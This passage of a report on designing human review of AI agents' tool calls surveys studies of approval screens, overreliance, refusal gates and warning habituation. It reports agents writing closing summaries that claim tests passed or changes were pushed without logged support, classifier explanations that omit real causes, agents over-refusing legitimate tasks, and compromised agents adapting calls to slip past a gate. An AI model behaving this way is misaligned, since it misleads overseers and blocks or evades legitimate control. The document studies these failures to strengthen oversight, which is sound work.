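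Research on AI advice gives reasons to expect both effects. In the usual experiment, an AI system recommends an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. Overreliance means accepting the recommendation when it is wrong. Many early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was more accurate alone than people were with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, and the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have looked like an improvement.

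Bansal and colleagues used tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged the tone of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations added no significant benefit over showing only how confident the AI was. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. In a pilot with beer reviews, explanations did less harm when they also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer.

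Unlike these explanations, a consequence statement contains no argument for a decision. But a reviewer who has seen many alarming statements may take a bland one as a recommendation to approve. The pilot result suggests including facts against approval, such as the second sheet, alongside the facts for it.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested that these disappointing results arise because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of being right. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many will accept the answer without checking it. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance on harder mazes but not on easy ones, and they worked better when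 they were easier to understand. People also relied less on wrong answers when correct answers earned them more money.

By this account, a consequence statement should help most when the agent's history is long and the evidence is quick to check. A statement without links to the evidence saves no checking effort, because the reviewer still has to search the log to verify it. A screen may also work less well in busy hours than in quiet ones.

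General warnings are a poor substitute for specific information. In a study of people seeking health information, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that messages about the risks of language models lowered people's trust in the models but did not make people more confident about when to rely on them. Explaining how the models generate answers did not increase that confidence either. A banner urging reviewers to check agents' work carefully would probably have the same weakness, because it doesn't identify which call to check or what to look for.

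*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two kinds of remedy for overreliance: encouraging people to consider the evidence themselves and helping them understand the AI system. An outcome counterfactual with links gives the reviewer evidence about the call, and a rule counterfactual helps them understand the gate.

### The ledger's test with 80 reviewers

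Hossain and colleagues tested their screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, against three others. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. After two practice trials, each volunteer approved or denied 12 calls from agents working on email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Six of the calls were harmful and six legitimate, and some came at the end of workflows with as many as 12 steps. Each session took about 20 minutes, and the study produced 960 decisions in total.

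The four screens gave the volunteers increasing amounts of help:

- The conventional prompt had only a short description of the action.
- The exact-call screen added the tool's arguments.
- The log screen also had the user's original restriction and a full list of events in order of time.
- The ledger contained the same facts as the log screen but linked the relevant events and stated their combined consequence.

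| Screen | Harmful calls approved | Legitimate calls approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Approvals of harmful calls fell by 30.8 percentage points from the top of the table to the bottom, while approvals of legitimate calls fell by 5.9 points. The volunteers with more information were therefore better at telling the two apart, since being more suspicious of every call would have reduced both more evenly.

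Most of the improvement came from additional facts. The exact arguments account for 11.7 of the 30.8 points, and the restriction and the log together account for another 10.8. The volunteers received the restriction and the log at the same time, so their separate effects are unknown. If the restriction produced most of that gain, a company could get much of the benefit by quoting one sentence from the user.

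The remaining 8.3 points are the difference between the log screen and the ledger, a comparison that tests whether assembling the facts helps the reviewer. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 harmful calls with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjustment for task type, workflow length, trial order and differences between people and scenarios, the estimated difference was −7.9 points (95% interval −19.7 to 3.8). The ledger may therefore prevent a large share of unsafe approvals, make no difference, or even do slight harm. The interval implies roughly a 90% probability that the ledger helps at all. A new study would need about 90 people per screen instead of 20 to have a good chance of confirming an effect of this size.

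Even in this comparison, something other than the consequence sentence could have produced the difference. The ledger also highlighted the relevant events, linked them to the statement and arranged the page differently.

The effect on legitimate calls is also uncertain. The adjusted difference between the ledger and the log was −1.7 points, with an interval from −10.9 to 7.5. Comprehension was about five points higher with the ledger, but that interval also includes zero. The clearest difference was that volunteers decided about five seconds faster with the ledger. They rated the two screens about equally demanding, at 43.0 and 44.3 on a workload scale, and both much more demanding than the conventional prompt, at 27.3. The consequence statement seems to save reviewers some of the work of connecting events, but they still have to read the events.

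The ledger should have helped most with harm that only the history reveals. Reviewers approved 29 of 80 such calls with the log and 22 of 80 with the ledger, a drop of about nine percentage points. But approvals fell by almost as much when the harm was visible in the call itself, from 10 of 40 to 7 of 40. This is weak evidence that both the ledger's layout and its assembled history contributed to the gain. In 12-step workflows, where reconstructing the history takes the most effort, approvals fell from 20 of 60 to 13 of 60, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' account would predict.

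When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 calls with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files, and propose a small diagram of the data's path or a step-by-step derivation. The study could also have missed a moderate benefit, since it had only 30 such decisions per screen. Volunteers with the log already did better on these calls than on harmful calls in general, which left less room for improvement.

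Harm was easier to catch under these conditions because half the calls were harmful and the volunteers had no other task. Even volunteers who saw the conventional prompt denied 45% of the harmful calls, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory because they did not register it in advance.

If the study's rates held at the example company, where reviewers see 8 harmful calls and 200 harmless ones in a day, the screens would compare roughly as follows.

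| Screen | Harmful calls denied, of 8 | Harmless calls denied, of 200 | Reviewing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional prompt | 3.6 | 17 | 57 minutes |
| Log | 5.4 | 25 | 134 minutes |
| Ledger | 6.1 | 28 | 115 minutes |

If each harmful call causes a loss of $20,000, the extra hour or so of reviewing would cost little by comparison. But in practice, reviewers who see 25 harmless calls for each harmful one would probably deny fewer calls of both kinds.

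The only published direct evidence for showing outcome counterfactuals to people who approve agents' calls appears to be this one comparison. It covered 480 decisions by 40 volunteers, and its result is consistent with no effect. The evidence is better for showing reviewers the exact call, the user's restriction and the relevant history. Adding outcome counterfactuals is reasonable, but a company that does so is relying mainly on theory and on studies of other tasks.

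### A better display and more confidence in wrong answers

Every consequence statement in the ledger study was correct. Hossain and colleagues call for a further study with deliberately wrong or incomplete statements, to test whether reviewers catch them. The closest evidence so far comes from three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. In each, 12 employees of a large technology company checked the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that uses a web browser.

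In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and could read a running list of its actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the price for a young person and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order. The participant read the log and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

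The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. These results are a reason to be cautious about adding diagrams to a review screen, though a diagram of where data came from might work better than one of what the agent did.

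The display in the third study combined the checklist with the full list of actions and linked each requirement to the evidence. Completed requirements had a green tick, unknown ones a yellow question mark and contradicted ones a red cross. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Result | Ordinary display | New display |
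| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display helped people find errors faster but not more often. The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. Their confidence also became less informative. They were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones with the ordinary display, but about equally sure of both with the new one. The study was small, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero.

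The researchers added the ticks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. This made the third study close to a test of wrong summaries. People did not catch more errors, even though they had links to the evidence. The researchers suspect that the visible ticks contributed to the false confidence.

In the ledger study, by contrast, volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. This may be because the ledger's statements came from a separate record of events and were all true. But the tasks also differed, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants had about five minutes to judge whether each answer found on the web was right, while the ledger study's volunteers decided whether a single call broke a stated restriction.

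### What agents write about their own work

Many approval prompts include a description written by the agent. In a September 2026 study of coding sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the reports that agents write at the end of a task with the logs. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. A language model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the types of action in the log, though a person might infer more or less.

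Reports left out about the same share of actions whether or not the developer later had to correct the agent's code. The share was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions that needed correction, so a reviewer cannot treat an incomplete report as a sign that the code needs correcting.

The reports were also less faithful when the agent departed from its plan. For 2,327 sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the order of actions in the report with the order in the agent's earlier plan and in the log. When the agent had followed its plan, the report matched the log. The further the agent had departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan rather than the log. They do not claim that this is deliberate, and it may come from the way language models summarise. But a reviewer most needs an accurate account when the agent has departed from its plan.

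Some of the agents' claims had no basis in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the text of the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared server, but the log contained no such command. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63. They drew this sample from claims that simple matching rules could not settle, so the share of unsupported claims overall is probably lower.

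These were closing reports, not requests for approval, and all came from coding agents. An agent that describes one pending call has less to leave out, but it can still misstate earlier steps, for example by writing "tests pass, ready to publish" when it has not run the tests. A review screen that includes the agent's explanation should label it as the agent's and place it below the recorded facts. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed result that no logged action verified. Here, the reviewer would see "no test run found" beside the agent's claim.

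### Security analysts who decide correctly but cannot say why

Security centres are the obvious place to look for evidence that explanations help people judge alerts. In a literature search, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese found 257 possibly relevant documents, but only one study, with four participants, had asked working analysts to justify their decisions about alarms. Another had asked ten analysts to assess software-generated explanations, but it did not measure whether the explanations improved their decisions.

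*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) studied 12 full-time analysts at a security centre in German-speaking Europe. The six test cases came from the centre's own records, and two were real threats while four were false alarms. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes to classify each case and write down the reason.

The analysts classified 60 of the 72 cases correctly, or 83%. Calling every case a false alarm would have scored 67%. The analysts also gave a valid reason in only 22 of the 60 correct cases. Their reasons were wrong or vague in another 35, and they gave no reason in the other three.

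The gap was largest for alarms that looked familiar. Eleven analysts recognised that one set of alarms was harmless, but only one explained that a firewall rule for developers had caused them. Some said the activity had seemed normal. By contrast, all 12 correctly classified a scheduled security scan, and eight explained it, because they could identify the scanner in the centre's list of equipment. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good reasons. One analyst, who finished in 18 minutes and expressed high confidence, wrote that one case was fine because the action had been prevented.

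The study measured the analysts' own explanations, so it does not show whether an explanation on the screen would have improved their decisions. Some analysts may also have given poor reasons because they were rushed, with about five minutes per case, or because they found it hard to put a sound judgement into words.

Many analysts complained afterwards of missing information, but almost everything they asked for was in the logs or the equipment list. The best performers had compared several log fields with that list, while the weakest had overlooked details such as addresses and domains. More data would not have helped those who missed the information they already had. The review screen for the email to the auditors should therefore show the relevant facts together, including whom the address belongs to, so that the reviewer does not have to look them up in another system.

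## Reviewing and explaining refused calls

The log of refused calls is worth reading because it includes the gate's mistakes, even though a refused call never runs and so leaves no damage to investigate. If the example company's 0.4% gate refused every call it stopped, it would refuse about 8 harmful calls and 40 harmless ones a day. Those 40 mistakes would cost $400 a day if each cost $10, and $40,000 if each cost $1,000.

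Wrong refusals also give people a reason to switch the gate off, as Target's security staff did with their tool's automatic deletion. If the example company switched off its gate, it would lose the 8 correct refusals along with the 40 wrong ones.

A run of refusals can also point to a problem with the agent. A confused agent may repeat the same call unchanged, while an agent controlled by an attacker may try several ways of reaching the same outside address. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 60 harmless calls has only about a 0.2% chance of three or more refusals, if the gate's errors are independent. The errors are often related, however, because one bad rule can refuse the same legitimate call repeatedly. A person therefore has to check what the refused calls have in common, and Claude Code allows for this by returning to manual approval after repeated blocks.

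### How serious the call was, and why the gate refused it

Software can work out what a refused call would have done (its outcome counterfactual) with the same methods as for a held call, but it should use the system's state at the time of the refusal. For example, if someone has since removed a customer list from a shared folder, a dry run today would make the refused call look harmless.

A rule counterfactual states what would have changed the gate's decision. The idea comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which is about automated decisions about people. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and adds that it would have granted the loan at £45,000. The applicant can use that information without knowing how the bank's software works. Wachter and colleagues wanted such statements to help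 people understand a decision, contest it, or change their situation to get a different result. The reviewer of a refused call can also use them to judge the rule.

The right explanation for a refused call depends on which alternative the reviewer has in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on philosophy and psychology to argue that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean "rather than leave it closed", "rather than open the window" or "rather than let Michael open it", and each version needs a different answer. A reviewer may ask why the gate refused an email rather than holding it, or why it refused this email but allowed yesterday's. *Explainable AI* (2017), which summarises Miller's survey, notes that such questions are often easier to answer than a plain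 "why", because the answer only has to cover the difference between the two cases. Even if a gate has hundreds of rules, the answer may involve only one or two.

Suppose the example company adds two rules for emails to external recipients. Rule 1 refuses an email if it contains customer data and has no approval ticket, which is a record of the data protection officer's consent. Rule 2 refuses an email if the attached file is larger than 10 MB. The table shows three refused emails, none of which had a ticket.

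| Refused email | If it had run | A change that would lift the refusal | What was at fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 MB of product photographs to the company's printer | The printer would have received the pictures it needs. | A file of 10 MB or less | Rule 2 |
| 1 MB customer list to an unknown address | A stranger would have received 4,200 customers' details. | An approval ticket | The call |
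| 12 MB of unpublished financial results to an unknown address | A stranger would have received the results before investors did. | A file of 10 MB or less | The call and the rules |

The outcome counterfactual distinguishes the photographs from the financial results, which would look alike from the rule counterfactual alone. The rule counterfactual shows that the gate stopped the financial results only because the file was large. The gate would have allowed a compressed copy, so the company needs a rule about unpublished results.

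### Finding the smallest change

An email that breaks both rules needs a more careful search. Suppose the agent attaches a 14 MB file to the email for the auditors. The file contains the sales figures and 13 MB of scanned invoices with the names and addresses of 300 customers, and there is no approval ticket. Let *E* mean that the recipient is external, *C* that the email contains customer data, *T* that it has a ticket, and *S* that the file is over 10 MB. The gate refuses the email when

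(*E* and *C* and not *T*) or (*E* and *S*)

| Change to the email | Rule 1 still refuses | Rule 2 still refuses | Refusal lifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal recipient | No | No | Yes |
| Approval ticket | No | Yes | No |
| No customer data | No | Yes | No |
| File of 10 MB or less | Yes | No | No |
| Ticket and smaller file | No | No | Yes |
| No customer data and smaller file | No | No | Yes |
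| Ticket and no customer data | No | Yes | No |

Sending the email to an internal recipient is the only change that would be enough by itself to avoid the refusal. Getting a ticket would work only if the file were also smaller. An employee who was told only about rule 1 would get a ticket, resend the email and be refused again.

Software can find these changes as follows:

1. Save the refused call with every fact that the rules used and the version of the rules in force.
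2. For each fact, list the other values it could realistically have. For a number, use the nearest value on the other side of a rule's limit, such as 10 MB.
3. Change one fact at a time and run only the gate's decision step on each version, so that no email leaves the company.
4. Record each change that lifts the refusal. Then try pairs and groups of three, skipping any combination that includes a change or pair already known to work.
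5. Discard changes that nobody could make, and rank the rest by how well they preserve the purpose of the task.
6. Put the result into a fixed sentence, such as "The gate would not have refused this email if it had had an approval ticket and a file of 10 MB or less."

The search takes seven runs for this email. With 20 facts, it could take up to 1,350, which is quick for written rules but expensive if each run uses a language model. A version of the email with a ticket and a smaller file would not be refused, but it would still go to a reviewer because the company holds all emails to outside addresses.

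For systems that work with numbers, Wachter and colleagues turn the search into a minimisation. If *x* is the original case, *x′* a changed one, *f* the system's score and *y′* the score wanted, the software looks for the *x′* that minimises

*λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term penalises a changed case whose score misses the target, and *d* measures how far that case is from the original. The software raises *λ* until the score is close enough to the target.

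The choice of distance measure *d* can change which factor the explanation points to. In one test of a model that predicted law students' grades, researchers asked what changes would give one student an average score. With one measure, the answer was to lower the student's earlier grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely change the entrance exam score. With another, it was to lower the exam score from 39 to 34 and leave the grade average the same. Without restrictions, the search also gave fractional values to a field that recorded race as 0 or 1, which is why the procedure above allows only realistic values.

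### When the smallest change is no help

*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) adapted the method to rule-based smart homes and offices. The software discards changes users cannot make, such as different weather, if it can find ones they can make. It suggests at most three changes at once. It ranks the remaining options by how many changes they involve, how recent the events were, how many side effects would follow and how unusual the circumstances were.

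Their own example shows the limits of such a ranking. Alice enters her living room and wonders why the lamp is on. The software answers that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. This answer is true and requires only one change, but it doesn't help Alice if she wants to sit in the dark. Sending the auditors' email to an internal recipient has the same drawback, because the auditors wouldn't receive it. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, so the review screen should list all three changes that lift the refusal.

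The best correction for this email, which the table omits, is to leave out the scanned invoices. That would remove the customer data and shrink the file to 1 MB, and the auditors would still get the sales figures. This one edit changes two of the facts that the rules use. Wachter and colleagues' method can miss such links because it treats facts as independent. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) avoids this problem for robots that follow a behaviour tree, a branching plan of conditions and actions. Its software models which facts affect which others, so a change to one carries through to the rest. It also saves past states of the robot and its surroundings so that it can explain earlier decisions.

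An explanation can also compare the refused call with a similar one that the gate allowed. Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems*, suggest such comparisons to help engineers judge whether a rule is too strict or too lenient. In their example, a loan system refuses Alex, whose debts take up 40% of his income, and accepts Charlie, whose debts take up 20%. The comparison also lists their credit scores, 680 and 700, although the rule that refused Alex used only the debts. A real allowed call can provide realistic changes to consider, but the software still has to test each difference to find out which ones mattered.

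The few results from users show which explanations people prefer, not whether explanations improve their decisions. Trapp and colleagues showed 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, six confusing scenes in a smart home or office. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation ("The lamp is on because..."), a counterfactual one and no explanation. Neither type was a clear favourite. Participants rated the causal explanations much clearer (4.24 against 2.94) but rated the content of the counterfactual ones slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53). They preferred causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change the situation. A review screen could therefore show the rule that blocked the call first, and below it the changes that would allow the call.

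Some evidence also supports using a fixed sentence in the last step of the procedure. Love and colleagues cite a user study in which people found a language model's explanations of a robot less understandable and less trustworthy than ones made from a template. A template also cannot add a reason that the search did not find.

### Checking a classifier's stated reason

When a written rule refuses a call, the software can identify the rule. A classifier built on a language model can write a reason for its decision, but that reason may not be what produced the decision. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test explanations of a model's behaviour by changing the prompt. The software collects 30 responses to the same prompt, and a second AI model looks for unexpected behaviour in them. The second model then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each editing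 the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.

In one case, a model chose two television shows from a list of 14 and included *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. Its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The stated reason left out the most important cause, which was the show's position.

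Planted hints give a rough measure of how often models omit such causes. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to explain answers that a hint had changed. Its explanations mentioned the hint in 1% of cases when the hint was a user's opinion on a moral question, and in 9% when it was a suggested answer to an exam question. For a much larger Qwen model, the figures were 0% and 38%. These were chat models responding to artificial hints, so a gate's classifier might do better or worse.

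The same method can test the reason given for a refusal. Suppose a classifier refuses the auditors' email and gives the external recipient as its reason. The software replaces the recipient with an internal one in both the call and the conversation, then runs the classifier 30 times on each version. If it refuses the original 29 times and the changed version twice, the test supports the stated reason. If it refuses the changed version 27 times, something else was enough to cause the refusal. That might be a file name such as `customer_dump.zip`, which the software can test by changing only the name.

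A failed test does not prove that the stated reason was irrelevant. The missing ticket was one of the two grounds for refusing the auditors' email, but adding a ticket does not change the decision by itself. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about discrimination. A counterfactual that changes an applicant's race shows that race affected the decision, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race had no effect. The software should therefore test pairs of changes before a reviewer rejects the classifier's explanation.

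A less demanding method would be to give the explanation to another AI model and ask it to predict what would change the decision. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the models' ordinary explanations did not improve the predictions. The researchers also trained models to explain themselves, but the resulting explanations helped weaker AI readers and misled stronger ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. A full set of experiments cost about $1 to $2 for each behaviour, so a company could afford to run them on a sample of refusals.

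### Matched cases for testing refusals

Rerunning a call shows what the gate responds to, but the company also needs to know whether it responds to the right things. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of nearly identical cases. The benchmark runs 13 models as agents in simulated workplaces, with conversations averaging 14.7 turns. In one case, a financial analyst asks the agent to summarise a confidential report and later to send it to an outsider without approval. In the matching "safe twin", the analyst asks the agent to send it to a colleague who is allowed to see it. The agent should refuse to send it in the first case and agree in the second.

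Attacks succeeded 4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, which wrongly refused 16% of the safe twins. They succeeded 58% of the time against Mistral Large 3, which still refused 32% of the safe twins, so frequent refusals don't show that a system is safe. Asif and colleagues call their results preliminary, and some of the figures conflict. They report that Llama-3.3-70B completed 98% of the safe twins and wrongly refused 9%, which adds up to 107% even though each run can have only one outcome. The benchmark also measures refusals by the agents themselves, not by a separate gate.

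The company can still use the method on its own gate. The auditors' email with the scanned invoices and the same email without them make a good pair. The gate should refuse the first and send the second to a reviewer. If the company tested only the first, a rule that refused every outside email would pass. Reviewers can collect such pairs from past refusals, and the company can rerun them whenever someone changes a rule.

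Asif and colleagues also describe branches, which start from a saved state just before a decision and try a different response. The system might narrow the call, ask for clarification, request approval or refer the call to a person instead of blocking it. The aim is to find the least restrictive response that prevents the harm. For the auditors' email, narrowing the call to the sales figures prevents the leak and still finishes the task, so the reviewer might conclude that refusing the call was stricter than necessary.

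Each branch has a status that shows how its result was obtained. "Executed" means the software ran the branch from the saved state, "validated" means fixed checks were enough to establish the effect, and "estimated" means the software inferred the result. The review screen should keep these labels because an estimate that a refused call would have been harmless is weak grounds for relaxing a rule.

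### Sampling, labels and appeals

At five minutes each, one person could review all 48 of the company's daily refusals in four hours. A shorter routine could cover 15. The software would draw ten at random from the whole day's refusals, then add the five with the most serious outcome counterfactuals among the rest. After 20 days, the random sample would contain 200 refusals, enough to estimate the share of wrong refusals to within about five percentage points. The five serious cases cannot be part of that estimate, because they are more likely than average to be correct refusals. They are included because the random draw alone would give any particular dangerous call only about a 21% chance of being reviewed.

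Repeated refused calls from one agent should appear as a single entry and move up the list, because an agent that keeps trying can eventually get a call through. In Asif and colleagues' tests, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 3% of set-ups after one run and at least once in 11% after ten.

The reviewer gives each refusal one label:

| Label | Example | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct refusal | A customer list was going to a stranger. | Find out why the agent made the call. |
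| Correct for the wrong reason | Only the file's size stopped the unpublished results. | Add the missing rule. |
| Wrong refusal | The printer needed the photographs. | Correct the rule and let the work continue. |
| Technical failure | The gate could not reach the ticket system. | Repair the fault and check the call again. |
| Unresolved | Nobody knows who owns the address. | Ask a second reviewer or the affected team. |

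Asif and colleagues likewise separate technical failures from uncertainty about how to judge a completed case. Software can suggest labels, but fixed checks alone are not enough. They missed 14% of the wrong refusals identified in the benchmark's final labels, while an AI judge alone missed 9% and the two together missed 4%. The final labels came from the same process with human review added, so these figures measure agreement with that process rather than independent accuracy.

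A daily sample is too slow for an employee whose work has stopped, so employees should also be able to appeal. Wachter and colleagues quote a non-binding passage of European data protection law that says people should be able to get a human to intervene in an automated decision, give their own view, receive an explanation and challenge the result. The passage concerns decisions about people, but the list suits refused calls too. The employee should be able to say what the call was for, and a different person should review the appeal and answer before the work is due.

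If the appeal succeeds, the agent should prepare the call again for the reviewer to approve. Any exception to the rule should have an owner and an expiry date, since exceptions in security centres tend to accumulate. Successful appeals help to find bad rules, but they undercount wrong refusals because some employees will give up or find another way to do the work.

The full reasons for a refusal should go to the reviewer and not to the agent, because a compromised agent could use them to find a version of the call that passes. Attackers in Asif and colleagues' tests similarly did better against every model when they could adapt to its responses.

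## Keeping reviewers attentive and testing whether they are

A reviewer can have the right facts on the screen and still not read them. Reviewers habituate to prompts that always look the same and pay less attention to them. They also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if every item looks different. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other, since redesigning the prompt does not make harmful calls more common.

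### Prompts that people stop seeing

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested 12 versions of a consent request on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made people less likely to agree. People agreed more readily the more the request looked like a software licence agreement, apparently because such agreements had trained them to accept anything similar. Reviewers may therefore accept an approval prompt that resembles a cookie banner out of a habit they formed elsewhere.

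Brain imaging suggests that attention to a repeated warning starts to decline almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and kept dropping after that. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs Over Time?*, found the same pattern over five days. Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018) quotes the researchers as saying that attention recovered somewhat from one day to the next, but not enough to offset the decline over the week.

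Behaviour is better evidence of whether people decide worse than a weaker visual response, which could mean that a familiar screen takes less effort to recognise. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in which people followed the advice in permission warnings much less often by the end of three weeks.

People ignore some warnings much more often than others. In mid-2013, Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, but only 23% of warnings about malicious software. Firefox users clicked past 33% and 7%. Chrome users also clicked past 82% of warnings about the most common certificate fault, compared with 57% of warnings about expired certificates. Habituation could explain that difference, but so could experience, if the most common fault was also the most often harmless.

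### Missing what rarely appears

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners look for weapons in X-rays of bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe's group later found the same effect with X-ray images of luggage and among newly trained airport screeners. Rarity seemed to make people more inclined to answer "nothing there" rather than less able to see the target.

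Haste may partly explain why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer and found that they missed few rare targets. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder images and found that people still missed many, even when they could correct their answers. An approval queue could easily use the same idea by waiting a few seconds before running an approved call, so that the reviewer can withdraw the approval.

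This research is relevant to the choice between the example company's two gates. About 1.8% of the calls that the 5% gate stops are harmful, compared with 17% for the 0.4% gate. If reviewers missed harmful calls at the rates in the 2005 experiment, they would catch about 70% of those stopped by the 5% gate and more than 84% of those stopped by the 0.4% gate. The second share is at least a fifth higher than the first, and it only has to be a twelfth higher for the 0.4% gate to prevent more harm. Tool calls are too different from pictures for these numbers to carry over, but reviewers probably also catch a larger share of harmful calls when harmful calls make up more of what they review.

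By the same reasoning, when a company makes its agents safer, harmful calls become rarer, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

### Fewer prompts, and prompts that change

Removing harmless prompts should help against both mechanisms, because reviewers see fewer prompts and a larger share of them are harmful. There is little direct evidence from agents. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but repetition may not have been the cause. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 prompts blocked no more overreach than people who saw 18.

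Another remedy is a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance each time. Anderson and colleagues found that people habituated to it less in two experiments, one using brain imaging and one tracking mouse movements. It kept its advantage throughout the five-day study, even though it had only four variations. In the three-week experiment by Vance and colleagues, people who saw changing warnings also became less compliant, but much more slowly than people who saw unchanging ones. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) puts the benefit at "20 percent more of the time", without saying whether that means 20 percentage points or a fifth more than before.

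Compliance with warnings is an incomplete measure for an approval queue, because a prompt that only made reviewers more cautious would raise compliance but also make them deny more legitimate calls. A changing layout also has a drawback, since someone who reviews 85 calls a day benefits from finding the recipient in the same place each time. It may work better to keep the layout fixed and give the most space to what differs between calls, such as "4,200 customers' names and addresses will leave the company". The words "This action requires approval" can be small because they are the same on every prompt.

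### Making the reviewer think first

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists several ways to make reviewers think before they approve. Reviewers could record their own view before they see a recommendation, or answer a question such as what assumption the approval rests on. It is a position paper without data, so evidence on whether these methods work has to come from other sources.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such designs with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, and people who enjoy demanding thought gained more than others. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that lets reviewers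 choose their own screen may lose the most effective one.

A held call often comes without a recommendation, but the gate may attach a risk label. The software could hide the label until the reviewer has made a provisional decision. It could also ask a question whose answer it can check, such as how many customers' details are in the attachment to the auditors' email. A free-text box is weaker, because a tired reviewer can type "looks fine" every time.

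At 15 seconds each, such questions would add 52 minutes to a day with 208 held calls, and answering them would also become routine. It makes sense to ask them only for irreversible calls and to vary the fact that reviewers have to give.

### A fixed order of investigation

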